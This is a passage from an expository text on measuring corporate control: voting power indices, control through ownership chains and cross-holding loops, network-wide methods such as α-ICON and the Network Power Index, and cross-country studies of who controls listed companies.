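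The two indices differ much more when ownership is scattered. Suppose Birch has 700 small holders with 0.1% each. Treating all combinations of votes as equally likely is like having each small holder toss a coin, so the small holders nearly always split close to evenly. With about 35% of the votes on each side, Alder's 30% decides the result. Alder's Banzhaf index is therefore close to 100%, while its Shapley–Shubik index is 43%, even though both calculations assume that all shares are voted.

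Neither index ranks a larger holder below a smaller one in the same company, but they can disagree about holders in different companies. For example, a shareholder might own 40% of a company in which three others own 20% each. This shareholder needs one ally for a majority and is pivotal when joining second or third out of four, which gives a Shapley–Shubik index of 50%. The 40% holder's vote is decisive for six of the eight possible combinations of the other holders, so the Banzhaf index is 75%. The 40% holder is therefore more powerful than Alder on the Shapley–Shubik index but less powerful on the Banzhaf index.

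The Shapley–Shubik index gives a lopsided split among the small holders as much weight as an even one. As Leech recounts in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), the sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that he saw no reason for very small and very large coalitions to count for so much. He also objected that the index models bargaining over a prize, whereas most votes decide whether to do something, and the winners can't divide up the consequences. These are good objections, but it is no more plausible to assume that shareholders vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. Shareholders who read the same accounts and hear the same advice will often vote the same way.

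The Banzhaf index is also very sensitive to assumptions about unidentified shareholders. Prigge describes a company whose only known large holder has 5%. If the unknown holders don't vote, the 5% holder's index is 100%. If they hold blocks of 1% each and all vote, the rescaled index is 5.4%. In another example, one holder has 17% and another has 15%. Ignoring the other shareholders gives the 17% holder all the power, but assuming they hold 1% blocks reduces that holder's figure to 14.2%.

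### Carrying an index up a chain

Researchers can calculate an index at each link and multiply the results, as Edwards and Weichenrieder did. Bertini, Mercik and Stach (2016), in *Indirect Control and Power*, illustrate this with a chain of four companies:

- A owns 40% of B, and two investors own 30% each.
- B owns 51% of C.
- C owns 25% of D, and three investors own 25% each.

A's index at B is 1/3, B's index at C is 1, and C's index at D is 1/4, so multiplying them gives A 1/12 of the power over D. Bertini and colleagues call this logical but warn that such products can add up to more than 100%.

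Even in this simple chain, the product differs from the index for the structure as a whole. A majority at D requires three of the four stakes, so A is pivotal only if exactly one of B's two other owners and exactly two of D's three other owners come before it in the queue. A must therefore come fourth among the six holders, which has a probability of 1/6. Of the ten trios that could come before A, six meet the condition. A's index is therefore 1/6 × 6/10 = 1/10, whereas the product is 1/12.

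In 1994, Gianfranco Gambarelli and Guillermo Owen published the first method for treating a chain as a whole. Their method replaces each company with the investors who can decide its vote, until only investors are voting. Ana has 60% of Alder, so she takes Alder's place at Birch and has the same power there as Alder would. That power is a third, 43% or 100%, depending on the other shareholders.

Replacing companies in this way can leave someone with most of the profits and no control. *Indirect control and power in mutual control structures* (Karos and Peters, 2015) gives an example in which one investor owns 60% of a company and another owns 40%. The company owns 80% of a second company, and the investor with 40% owns the other 20% directly. That investor's cash-flow rights in the second company are 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 52%. But the investor with 60% of the first company decides how its 80%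 stake votes, so the investor with 52% of the profits can never outvote them.

### Does a listed company have a controller?

Aminadav and Papaioannou (2016), in *Corporate Control around the World*, used the Shapley–Shubik index instead of a fixed voting threshold to classify more than 40,000 listed companies in 127 countries. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the index of every shareholder in each company, with half of the votes as the mark to pass.
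2. Treat a shareholder whose index is at least 75% as the controller. If there is none, the company is widely held.
3. Trace each controller up the chain to an ultimate controller.
4. Find shareholders in the same company that have the same ultimate owner, add their votes together, and calculate the index again.

The last step can reveal that a company that looks widely held is actually controlled. If three shareholders hold 30% each, they each have an index of one third. But if one person owns two of those shareholders, that person has 60% of the votes and an index of 100%. The Russian mining company Mechel had three large shareholders registered in Cyprus, with roughly 24%, 23% and 12%, and all three belonged to the businessman Igor Zyuzin.

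At Fiat Industrial in 2012, the largest shareholder was Exor, with 30.5%. The Agnelli family's private holding company had another 16.1% and also owned 59.1% of Exor. Exor's stake alone would not have been enough for control if the holding company had been independent, because other shareholders could have joined it in opposing Exor. Since the two were linked, their stakes were combined to give 46.6%, and Aminadav and Papaioannou classified Fiat Industrial as controlled by the family.

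Aminadav and Papaioannou count each family as one shareholder. They sorted 63,839 individual shareholders into 20,334 families and added up each family's votes. Three members of the Quandt family, with 12.6%, 17.4% and 16.3% of BMW, therefore count as one controlling shareholder with 46.3%. Aminadav and Papaioannou acknowledge that relatives in a dispute may not vote together, but treating relatives as unrelated would misclassify many family firms. Unrelated shareholders who have agreed to vote together still count separately.

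The procedure also needs a threshold. Any threshold above 50% ensures that a company has at most one controller, and 75% is a stricter choice. By the formula for scattered holders, a single large shareholder needs about 43% of the votes to reach the 75% threshold if everyone votes. But Aminadav and Papaioannou report controlling stakes as small as 20%, so their calculation must leave out many of the small holders' shares in at least some companies. They cite an even smaller stake, 16.4% of the retailer Carrefour, as an example of control with a small holding.

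Whether Ana controls Cedar also depends on turnout. By this test, Alder controls Birch only if Birch's small holders vote no more than 57% of their shares. Birch, which holds 40% of Cedar, controls it if Cedar's small holders vote no more than 89% of theirs. If both conditions hold, Ana is Cedar's ultimate controller. If every shareholder votes, both companies are widely held.

### Scoring everyone in a group of companies

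Other indices measure power over a whole group of companies and score the companies as well as the investors. Suppose Carl owns the 40% of Alder that Ana doesn't, and Dora and Emil again own 35% of Birch each.

Karos and Peters first list, for each company, every combination of holders that controls it directly or indirectly. They then calculate each player's Shapley–Shubik index for each company. A player's score is the sum of its index values across all companies, minus 1 if anyone controls that player. The scores in a group always add up to zero.

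Ana controls Alder alone, which gives her 1. At Birch, any two of Ana, Alder, Dora and Emil have control, except Ana and Alder together, because their votes are the same 30%. Ana is therefore pivotal at Birch only if she comes second and follows Dora or Emil, which has a probability of 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. Alder also has 1/6, and Dora and Emil have 1/3 each. Ana's score is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6. Alder's is 1/6 − 1 = −5/6, and Birch, which controls no one, has −1.

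As Bertini and colleagues describe it, the method in Mercik and Łobos's *Index of Implicit Power as a Measure of Reciprocal Ownership* (2016) takes each winning coalition and divides one point equally among any members who could break it up by leaving. At Alder, Ana could break up both winning coalitions (herself alone, and herself with Carl), so she gets 2 points and Carl gets none. At Birch, three pairs can win, so Alder, Dora and Emil get 1 point each. The method then splits Alder's point at Birch equally between its shareholders, Ana and Carl. Finally, it adds up the points and converts them to percentages.

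| Measure | Ana | Carl | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index at Birch, investors only | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Karos–Peters score, whole group | 7/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mercik–Łobos share, whole group | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Carl's 10% is hard to defend. Equal division gives him half of Alder's influence at Birch, but he has no say in what Alder does there because he loses every vote at Alder if Ana opposes him.

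The Karos–Peters score has a problem: it depends on whether shell companies are counted. Karos and Peters imagine an investor who controls a company that in turn controls three others. The investor's score is 5/2 and the company's is 1/2. If the company in the middle is only a shell, they suggest leaving it out, which raises the investor's score to 3 even though the investor's control hasn't changed. They accept that researchers must decide which companies are real players before calculating anything, but investigators often don't know which ones are.

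Both indices have been applied to Volkswagen before mid-June 2013, when important decisions needed 80% of the votes. Porsche SE, controlled by the Porsche and Piëch families, had 50.7%, the German state of Lower Saxony had 20%, Qatar had 17% and other shareholders had 12.3%. A proposal needed the support of the families, Lower Saxony and either Qatar or the other shareholders. If the other shareholders vote as a block, the Shapley–Shubik index is 5/12 for the families, 5/12 for Lower Saxony and 1/12 each for Qatar and the others. Lower Saxony was therefore as powerful as the families on these decisions, although the families could win any simple-majority vote on their own.

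Karos and Peters left out the small shareholders, which made Qatar indispensable and gave it the same score as Lower Saxony, 0.53. Bertini and colleagues included them and got 0.70 for Lower Saxony and 0.17 for Qatar. Including the small shareholders, who might not vote at all, therefore cut Qatar's score by more than two thirds.

Researchers have since proposed more indices but have not settled on one. In *Aggregated Power Indices for Measuring Indirect Control in Complex Corporate Networks*, Stach, Mercik and colleagues (2023) proposed several that allow for small unidentified shareholders. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) sorted the methods for measuring power in networks into six families, one based on game theory, and found no framework that unifies them.

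### Comparing the indices with real companies

Leech explains why we can seldom test a power index by checking whether shareholders with high scores win more votes. Few shareholders attend company meetings, and many fund managers prefer to back the existing management or apply pressure in private. A shareholder that could win a vote often gets what it wants without one. Open contests are informative but too rare for statistical analysis.

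Leech compared the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices with what case studies and experts suggest about control, using 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder. By that standard, the largest holder's index should be close to 100% almost always when its stake is above 30%, often when it is 20–30%, sometimes when it is 15–20%, and almost never when it is below 15%. The Banzhaf index met these criteria, but the Shapley–Shubik index failed most of them, usually because it was too low for the largest holder.

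This result is weaker than it looks. If everyone votes and the other shareholders are all tiny, the Shapley–Shubik index for a 30% stake is about 43%, so it can't pass. But experts may believe that 30% brings control precisely because small shareholders don't vote, and with low enough turnout the Shapley–Shubik index is 100% too. Leech's calculations assumed that all shares are voted, so the comparison may reflect that assumption more than which index is better.

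Statistical tests have produced mixed results. In the studies that Prigge reviewed, the Banzhaf index explained shareholder returns in Britain better than the square of the largest holder's vote share did, but a Spanish study found no real difference between votes and either index. The Shapley–Shubik index had a slight edge over votes in explaining the turnover of British executive directors. The outcomes studied all have many causes besides shareholder power. Prigge's own test on board seats gave the indices no advantage over votes for the largest shareholder, but it included only 51 companies without a majority holder, where a better measure would have been most useful.

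Rockefeller's fight for Standard Oil of Indiana has a known result, so it can be used to check power indices. With 14.5% of the votes and the rest widely scattered, his Shapley–Shubik index would have been about 17% at full turnout, and his Banzhaf index close to 100%. The first figure looks too low for someone who had long been in control, and the second doesn't reflect the risk that he might lose. Both indices count only the votes that come with shares, so they leave out managers like Colonel Stewart, who could collect other shareholders' votes.

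## Tracing control through loops and very large networks

Following an ownership chain upwards works only if the chain has a top. Suppose Dana owns 20% of company X, company Y owns the other 80%, and X owns all of Y. A search that moves from each company to its largest shareholder would alternate between X and Y forever. A researcher could program the search to skip companies it has already visited. At a 10% threshold, Dana would then be the only person found and would be classed as the ultimate controller, although Y has four times as many votes in X.

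Loops like this are very hard to find in a database of millions of companies, where thousands of routes may connect the same two firms. Researchers who work at that scale have mostly stopped following chains one at a time and instead calculate results for the whole network together.

### All of the profits and none of the control

Francesco Brioschi, Luigi Buzzacchi and Massimo Colombo published the standard treatment of cash-flow rights in 1989. They write one equation for each company and solve the equations together, instead of searching through the ownership chains. Abeltino and colleagues regard this treatment as a direct forerunner of the later network methods.

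Let *o* be Dana's total share of X's profits. She receives 20% directly. Another 80% goes to Y, and because X owns all of Y, her share of Y's profits is the same as her share of X's. So

*o* = 0.2 + 0.8*o*, which gives *o* = 1.

Dana has a claim on all X's profits. If X pays out $100, she receives $20 and Y receives $80. Y passes the $80 back to X, which pays it out again, and this time Dana receives $16. The payments of $20, $16, $12.80 and so on add up to $100.

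For a larger network, put the stakes in a square table, or matrix, called *A*, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the fraction of company *j* that holder *i* owns. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the products of stakes along every chain of two links, multiplying again gives the chains of three links, and the total over chains of every length is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹,

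where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the rule that gave Ana 7.2% of Cedar, extended to networks with endlessly many routes.

The formula gives sensible results for Dana but not for Y, whose share of X comes out as 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or 400%, because the formula counts the same money each time it passes through Y. *Controlling firms through the Majority Voting Rule* (Chapelle and Szafarz, 2005) uses a correction that multiplies each holder's row by the fraction of that holder that nobody in the network owns. That fraction is 1 for Dana and 0 for X and Y, so Dana's share stays at 100% and the two companies' shares become 0.

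X's directors decide how X votes its shares in Y, so they choose Y's board, which casts 80% of the votes at X's meeting. X's directors therefore control 80% of the votes that are supposed to hold them to account. They need no claim on the profits to do this, whereas the controller of a pyramid has a small one.

We can't identify those people from the percentages either. Whoever runs X controls Y's votes and can use them to stay in charge of X. If Dana somehow got her own candidates onto X's board, the same 80% would then protect them.

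If Y bought Dana's shares as well, her equation would become *o* = *o*, which is true for any number, and the matrix would have no inverse. The two companies would own each other completely, with no outside shareholders. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, required that no group of firms be wholly owned by firms within the group, and wrote that real data always meet this condition.

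The Vanguard Group's ownership resembles a loop. Five funds that Vanguard manages own the company, with about a fifth each, according to Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2023) in *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network*. But managing a fund is not the same as holding shares in it, so ownership data show the funds at the top of an ordinary chain, with no loop.

### Silencing the loop's votes

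Company law deals with the simplest loops directly. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a subsidiary cannot be a shareholder of its own holding company, so Y could not normally own its 80% of X. Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a subsidiary hold shares in its parent, but if the parent holds a majority of the subsidiary's voting shares, the subsidiary's shares in the parent carry no votes and do not count towards a quorum. In Delaware, Dana's 20% would therefore give her all the votes at X as well as all the profits, as one would expect for the sole outside owner.

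When some shares can't be voted, each remaining share carries more weight, which sometimes gives one shareholder a majority. Chapelle and Szafarz give the example of the Belgian holding company GBL, which held 4.5% of its own shares in 2003. Its largest shareholder had 48.8% of the capital but 51% of the votes, because the shares GBL held in itself didn't count.

These rules apply only when one company has a majority of another or some similar form of control, so they may not cover a wider loop. Suppose X, Y and a third company, Z, each own 40% of each of the other two, and Dana owns the remaining 20% of each. She is still entitled to all the profits. No company is another's subsidiary, but the boards of the other two cast 80% of the votes at each company's shareholder meetings.

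Loops also exist where the law discourages them. In *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021) were surprised to find some in the British register of people with significant control, which lists holders of more than 25% of a company. They repeatedly removed every company or holder that had no owners or no holdings among those left. After 12 rounds, 517 of about 8.1 million companies and holders remained, mostly pairs of companies that owned shares in each other. Loops are therefore rare in Britain, at least among stakes large enough for the register.

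### Rules that look for majorities

Chapelle and Szafarz adapted the matrix method to measure control. They start with a matrix of votes and adjust it one company at a time. If one holder has more than half of a company's votes, that holder gets 100% of the control and the others get none. If no one has a majority, all holders keep their percentages. The corrected matrix calculation then gives each ultimate owner's control of every company. Dividing that by the owner's cash-flow rights gives a control ratio, which shows how much the two differ.

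They insist on applying the majority rule before multiplying anything. Applying it afterwards would attribute control to anyone with more than half of the cash-flow rights, such as the investor in Karos and Peters's example who had 52% of the profits but could never win a vote.

Chapelle and Szafarz applied the method to the group of the Belgian businessman Albert Frère, which had 22 shareholdings on up to seven levels at the end of 2003. His family had full control of the holding company CNP with 40.4% of the cash-flow rights, a ratio of control to cash-flow rights of 2.5. The highest ratio, 14.9, was for the oil company TotalFinaElf, where the family's measured control was only 3.3%. A high ratio therefore indicates a very small claim on the profits rather than a large degree of control.

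Frère and a Canadian partner, the Desmarais family, each owned half of a company through which the group held some of its largest investments. The method gives each side 50% control of that company and passes the same figure down the chain. With a threshold of 49.9%, both would have had full control of the same companies, which is why Chapelle and Szafarz reject any threshold below one half.

The method can understate an owner's control when their votes come through several routes. Suppose Carl has a majority of one company and 30% of a second, and the first company owns 25% of the second. He controls 55% of the second company's votes, so he wins every vote. But neither the 30% nor the 25% is a majority, so the rule leaves both unchanged, and the calculation gives him 55% of the control instead of 100%. The method gives no answer for Dana's loop. Y's 80% of X becomes 100%, and X already has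 100% of Y, so the two companies wholly control each other and the equations have no solution.

A rule common in company-control databases closes the gap by pooling votes first. A holder controls a firm if the holder and the firms it already controls together have more than half of the votes. The input is a list of stakes, and the output is a list of who controls whom:

1. Start with one holder and find every company in which that holder has a majority.
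2. Add the votes of those companies to the holder's own.
3. Look for companies in which the combined votes are now a majority, and add them to the list.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

Carl controls the first company in round one and the second in round two. The list can only grow, so the procedure always finishes, even when there are loops. Starting from Dana, it finds nothing, because Dana's 20% of X is not a majority. Starting from X, it adds Y in the first round and X itself in the second, because Y owns 80% of X. A database entry showing that X controls itself looks strange, but it is accurate, and it is a useful sign that no one outside the loop is the ultimate controller.

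The rule misses two kinds of control. The first is any control that rests on less than half of the votes, so in Ana's chain the rule stops at Alder, which has only 30% of Birch. The second is control that depends on itself, as in the cross-holding where just over 10% of each company was enough for a majority at both. There, the rule finds no majority to start from. One could instead assume that the controller already has both companies and check that the votes add up, which they do. But in Dana's loop this check succeeds for Dana, for X's present managers and for a stranger with no shares, as long as they are already in charge.

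### The 737 holders

Vitali and colleagues wanted to measure control over companies worldwide rather than find the controller of each one. Their measure, network control, starts from a matrix *C* of direct control and a list of company sizes, measured by revenue. For holder *i* it is

*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*c*ⱼ,

where *v*ⱼ is the revenue of company *j*. The first sum is the revenue of the companies that *i* controls directly, and the second is whatever those companies control in turn. The result is an amount of money: the revenue over which the holder has some influence.

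The study first converts shares into control, using three models. The linear model uses the percentages unchanged. The relative model squares each holder's share and divides it by the sum of all the squares, so a 20% stake counts for a great deal when the other holders are tiny. The threshold model, used for the main results, gives all control to a majority holder. Where nobody has a majority, smaller stakes apparently keep their percentages, since a 10% stake counts as 10% in the supplement's worked example.

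Loops also inflate the formula's results in that example, which has six firms worth 1 each. Before any correction, one firm is credited with control over 54, nine times the value of the whole network. Deleting the links that point to a firm before calculating its score brings that firm down to about 3.7. Vitali and colleagues also describe a second problem, which they say nobody had noticed, with owners just outside a loop. An outsider with 10% of one firm gets credit for the whole loop, as Dana does, because everything that circulates eventually flows out to her. They solved this by calculating the loop first and then passing up only the outsider's direct share. If X and Y are worth 1 each, this reduces Dana's control under the linear model from 2 to 0.4, or 20% of the total. Under the threshold model, she gets nothing.

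"The Network of Global Corporate Control" (2011) started from 43,060 transnational companies in the 2007 edition of Orbis, a commercial database. Each held at least 10% of the shares of companies in more than one country, and the selection was meant to include only one company from each multinational group. Tracing every recorded ownership link up and down from these companies produced a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with about a million links.

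A group of 737 holders, 0.61% of those possible, held 80% of the network control over these transnational companies' revenue. By comparison, 4.35% accounted for 80% of the revenue itself. The number of holders with 80% of the control was 763 under the linear model and 648 under the relative model.

The network was shaped like a bow tie, with a core of 1,318 companies at the knot. Each core company owned at least an indirect stake in all the others. About 5,600 owners and companies were upstream of the core and some 325,000 were downstream. Core companies held about three-quarters of one another's shares, and 147 of them, including 115 financial firms, accounted for nearly 40% of all control in the network. Barclays ranked first among all holders, with about 4% of control, and the top 50 holders together had just under 40%.

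Vitali and colleagues called the top holders in the core an economic "super-entity", a phrase that suggests more than they showed. They acknowledged that no study had established whether this group had ever acted as a bloc, and that researchers disagreed about how much financial institutions use their votes. Three-quarters of the core's shares amounts to a voting majority only if hundreds of banks, insurers and fund managers vote the same way.

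*The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) makes two more technical criticisms. Network control doesn't pool votes, so Carl's 30% and 25% never become a majority. It also counts control twice. If Carl has a majority of a company that has a majority of another, both he and the company in between are given full control of the one at the bottom. The 80% is therefore a share of a total that counts some revenue more than once, so Abeltino and colleagues are wrong to describe it in their review as 80% of the revenue. All three models share these features, so their similar results don't answer the criticisms.

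The ranking also relies on the database's record of who each holder is. The Depository Trust Company, which keeps shares on behalf of banks and brokers, ranks 39th, and Capital Group Companies and Capital Group International appear separately, in second and 49th place.

Vitali and colleagues ranked State Street fifth and Vanguard eighth by network control. When Mizuno and colleagues calculated network control on data for 2016, State Street came 485th and Vanguard 96,635th. Mizuno and colleagues took this as evidence that the measure misses scattered stakes. But their version of the threshold model sets every stake below one half to zero, and Vitali and colleagues' version doesn't seem to, so some of the difference in ranks may come from the difference in models.

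### Following the stakes with α-ICON

Polovnikov and colleagues returned to multiplying stakes, with a penalty for long routes. Their method, α-ICON, takes the matrix *A* of shareholdings and a number α between 0 and 1, and calculates

*A* + α*A*² + α²*A*³ + … = *A*(*I* − α*A*)⁻¹.

At α = 0 only direct stakes count, and when α is close to 1 nearly all routes count in full. The penalty on indirect routes also keeps the sum finite when the network contains loops. The output is a ranked list of owners for each company. The last step removes any owner that somebody else owns, leaving only the people and companies at the top.

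Polovnikov and colleagues also tested their answers, which is unusual in this field. Companies with securities on American markets have to list their subsidiaries in their filings, and 1,007 British subsidiaries on those lists had a traceable route to their parent in the British register. With α at 0.999, α-ICON ranked the correct parent first for 96.1% of them. The figure was 89.4% for Polovnikov and colleagues' own implementation of Mizuno and colleagues' Network Power Index, and 38.5% for an index based only on direct stakes. The difference was greatest in long chains. For the 16 subsidiaries ten links below their parent, α-ICON was right in all 16 cases and the Network Power Index in one.

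The test is easier than it sounds. It left out 355 pairs of parents and subsidiaries with no route between them in the register. Counting those as failures would reduce 96.1% to about 71%. That drop would reflect gaps in the data more than flaws in the formula, but it matters to anyone who has to use the data. Much of the accuracy also depends on the last step, without which the method was right only 49.2% of the time. A company that lists another as its subsidiary usually has an undisputed majority of it, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method works when control is in doubt.

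In those cases, a method that multiplies stakes can easily go wrong. Polovnikov and colleagues describe a British group with two owners, Ranjit Boparan with 50–75% and Bajlinder Boparan with 25–50%. Their method gives him total control equivalent to 73 companies and her the equivalent of 24, although she would always lose a vote between the two of them. The calculation uses the midpoints of the stakes because the register reports only ranges. For Dana's loop, α-ICON gives her 0.2/(1 − 0.8α²), or 99.2% of X when α is 0.999, and names her as the ultimate controller, although the result shows only that she gets the profits.

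### Simulating the votes

The Network Power Index takes the Shapley–Shubik idea, that power is the chance of casting the vote that completes a majority, and applies it to every company at once. The inputs are the stakes and the size of the majority required, and the output is the probability that each ultimate owner controls each company. Mizuno and colleagues estimate it by simulation:

1. Give every shareholder and company its own name as a label.
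2. For each company, put the shareholders in random order and find the one whose votes complete a majority. The company takes that shareholder's label.
3. Pool the votes of all holders with the same label, and repeat step 2 many thousands of times.
4. Discard the early rounds, and count how often each company carried each label.

In one example, three shareholders own 40%, 30% and 30% of a company, so each has a one-third chance of control. But one of the 30% holders is a company half owned by the other. Half of the time, that owner controls both stakes, which gives it 60% of the votes and certain control. The rest of the time its chance is one-third, so its overall probability of control is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. The 40% holder's probability falls to one-sixth. The weakest-link rule and the product of stakes would not show so large a reversal.

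The simulation also gets Dana's position right. Y completes the majority at X in any order, and X does the same at Y, so the two companies exchange labels and Dana's never appears. To keep one label from spreading permanently through a loop, the program occasionally gives a company its original label back. This practical fix has no theory behind it, and the result for X or Y depends partly on chance.

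The index works less well for large companies that have many shareholders of their own. In 2016, BlackRock ranked first in the world by the direct version of the index and 31,340th by the network version. The simulation assumes that whoever completes a majority at BlackRock controls every vote BlackRock casts, so nearly all of its power passes up to its own shareholders, the largest of which had 21%. Taken literally, this result means that BlackRock's managers have almost no say in how it votes. Mizuno and colleagues present the index as a measure of potential power and leave open whether the owners use it.

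Their 2023 measure, Network Power Flow, restores power to the intermediate companies. It uses the same simulated votes but measures how much control passes through each holder on its way down. Suppose two investors each own half of company D, which owns 45% of E. One of them also owns 10% of E directly, a third investor owns the remaining 45%, and E owns a majority of F. D's votes decide who controls E, and therefore F, in 5/12 of the simulated cases. D's score is 1 for itself plus 5/12 each for E and F, or 1 + 2 × 5/12 = 11/6.

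In revenue-weighted data for December 2020, BlackRock scored $7.87 trillion on the flow measure and almost zero on the Network Power Index. A further calculation distinguishes holders that act for one owner from those that can act for themselves, by squaring each ultimate owner's probability of controlling the holder and adding the results. The Chinese agency that supervises state-owned companies scores 1, because the government always controls it, and BlackRock scores 0.05.

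Loops inflate the flow measure because control goes round them more than once. Mizuno and colleagues multiply by 0.85 at each link to limit this, but in Dana's loop X and Y still score about 6.7 companies each, when there are only two. In a real example, the database records the French banking group BPCE as both owning and belonging to its regional banks. BPCE scored $2.50 trillion on the flow measure and $0.39 trillion on the Network Power Index. Multiplying by 0.85 also lowers scores for long chains without loops, so they divided all the scores by 0.59, the slope of a line fitted to their results. Such adjustments affect the ranking less than the dollar amounts.

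Both measures assume one vote per share, and in the 2023 study Mizuno and colleagues also assumed that shareholders missing from the database vote with management. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) describes one measure as suited to locating the decisive investor and the other to locating the funds and holding companies through which control passes. It adds that worldwide totals don't show who controls any specific firm.

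### Which method finds whom

Abeltino and colleagues rated all the methods except the two majority rules on how well they identify ultimate controllers and how well they capture the power of intermediaries. The table shows these ratings beside each method's result for Dana's loop.

| Method | Who controls X in Dana's loop? | Ultimate controllers | Intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapelle and Szafarz's majority rule | No solution | – | – |
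| Repeated majority rule | X and Y, each through the other | – | – |
| Network control, threshold model | Y, and X controls Y | Good | Fair |
| α-ICON | Dana, with 99.2% | Excellent | Fair |
| Network Power Index | X or Y, partly by chance | Excellent | Fair |
| Network Power Flow | X and Y, with inflated scores | Good | Excellent |

The ratings reflect the reviewers' judgement, not a test. On their scale, "excellent" means a method is both widely validated and suited to the task. That is generous to α-ICON and the Network Power Index, since the main evidence is one set of 1,007 subsidiaries. The top rating for α-ICON makes sense if the ultimate controller is whoever is at the top of the chain, but less sense if it is whoever can win a vote, because Dana can't win one.

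For an ordinary group with a majority at every link, the choice of measure hardly matters. Polovnikov and colleagues found that α-ICON and the Network Power Index produced the same four largest holders in Britain and mostly the same top 25, and only one of those 25 had a loop anywhere in its network. The results differ for companies like Vanguard. In 2020, Vanguard had almost no power of its own on the Network Power Index, because its funds own it, but $7.73 trillion on Network Power Flow, because the votes pass through it.

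## Who is found at the top, and what the separation of control from profit does to companies

Researchers who trace the control of listed companies usually find a family, a government or no controlling owner at the top. How often they find each depends on the country, the size of the companies and the control threshold. The table shows the percentage of companies in each category in three studies. "Others" are mostly widely held banks and companies, but in the last row they also include unlisted companies whose owners the researchers could not identify.

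| Listed companies | Threshold | Nobody | Families | States | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 largest in each of 27 wealthy economies, about 1995 | 10% | 24 | 35 | 20 | 21 |
| The same companies | 20% | 36 | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| 1,301 in eight East Asian economies, 1996 | 10% | 4 | 68 | 8 | 20 |
| The same companies | 20% | 18 | 60 | 6 | 16 |
| The same companies | 40% | 77 | 16 | 2 | 5 |
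| 26,843 in 85 countries, 2012 | 20% | 54 | 16 | 5 | 25 |

La Porta and colleagues, whose results fill the first two rows, chose large companies in rich countries because scattered ownership was most likely there. At the 20% threshold, they found no controller in all 20 British companies, 18 of the 20 Japanese companies and 16 of the 20 American companies. But almost every company in Argentina, Austria, Belgium, Greece, Hong Kong, Israel and Portugal had one. The state controlled 70% of the Austrian companies and 45% of the Singaporean companies. Families controlled 45% of medium-sized companies at the 20% threshold and 53% at the 10% threshold. The samples contain only listed companies, so they leave out every business that a family or a state owns outright and understate how much families and states control.

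The East Asian figures come from Claessens and colleagues and depend heavily on the threshold used to define a controller. In about three-quarters of the companies, the largest owner had between 10% and 40% of the control. In Korea, the share of companies with no controller was 13% at the 10% threshold, 41% at 20% and 94% at 40%. Korean families probably had more control than this suggests, since the figures ignore votes held through unlisted affiliates. Claessens and colleagues left out Japan, where most companies had scattered owners. Japan had supplied 1,240 of the 2,980 companies in their 2000 study.

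For Western Europe, Faccio and Lang classified 36.93% of 5,232 companies as widely held and 44.29% as family-controlled. Their family figure includes unlisted companies that they counted as families because they lacked data. Aminadav and Papaioannou, the source of the last row of the table, put such companies in a separate category, which accounts for 15.5% of their sample. If families controlled all of them, the family share would double to about 32%. Part of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from how they classify these companies.

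Aminadav and Papaioannou had the fullest data for 2012, the year in the table, and found no controller in just over half of the companies. Much of the difference from earlier studies may come from the method of averaging. Their figure counts each company equally, which gives more weight to the United States, Canada and Britain, where there are many listed companies and few controllers. La Porta and colleagues averaged across countries, so Austria counted as much as the United States. Averaged that way, Aminadav and Papaioannou's data show no controller in 37% of listed companies, almost the same as La Porta and colleagues' 36%, though the match is partly luck because the two studies cover different countries and sizes of company.

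A company without a controller may still have large shareholders. Only 9% of the companies in the 2012 data had no shareholder above 5%, while another 45% had at least one with between 5% and 20%. When Aminadav and Papaioannou used the Shapley–Shubik index instead of the 20% threshold, 7.2% of the companies gained a controller and 2.4% lost one, which reduced the share without a controller from 54% to 49%. States controlled only 5% of the companies, but these made up 14% of total market value.

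The share of companies in each category barely changed during the financial crisis, although many individual companies switched categories. Aminadav and Papaioannou could follow 9,957 companies from 2004 to 2012. Of these, 44% never had a controller, 20% kept the same one and 6% passed from one controller to another. The other 30% moved at least once between having a controller and having none, in some cases perhaps because a small change took a stake across the 20% line. All these figures are old. The most recent example Gugler and Peev give of such a study uses 2017 data.

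La Porta and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to law. They argue that owners keep their votes where the law does little to stop controllers from enriching themselves at other shareholders' expense, because giving up control would leave them as vulnerable minority shareholders. At the 20% threshold, 48% of large companies had no controller in countries with good shareholder protection, compared with 27% elsewhere. Aminadav and Papaioannou found a similar pattern after allowing for region, industry and national income. Companies in countries with French-style civil law were 20 to 23 percentage points more likely to have a controller than companies in common-law countries such as Britain.

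Aminadav and Papaioannou report that Clifford Holderness studied 8,076 companies in 32 countries and argued that this link was weak and statistically insignificant. Countries with stricter labour laws also tend to have more controlled companies. A country's labour laws tend to be about as strict as its other laws, so it is hard to tell which laws matter by comparing countries.

### What $1 million is worth to Ana

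Bebchuk and colleagues used a simple model to calculate how much value a controller with a small claim on the profits would sacrifice for private gain. They divided each project's value into cash, which all shareholders receive in proportion to their claims, and private benefits, which only the controller gets.

Suppose a controller can choose between two projects. The worse one is worth less in total by an amount *L*, but gives the controller extra private benefits of *G*. The cash for shareholders is then lower by *L* + *G*, because the total is smaller and the controller takes more of it. A controller with a fraction α of the cash-flow rights bears α(*L* + *G*) of this loss and gains *G*. The controller therefore prefers the worse project if

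*G* > α(*L* + *G*), which is the same as *L* < *G* × (1 − α)/α.

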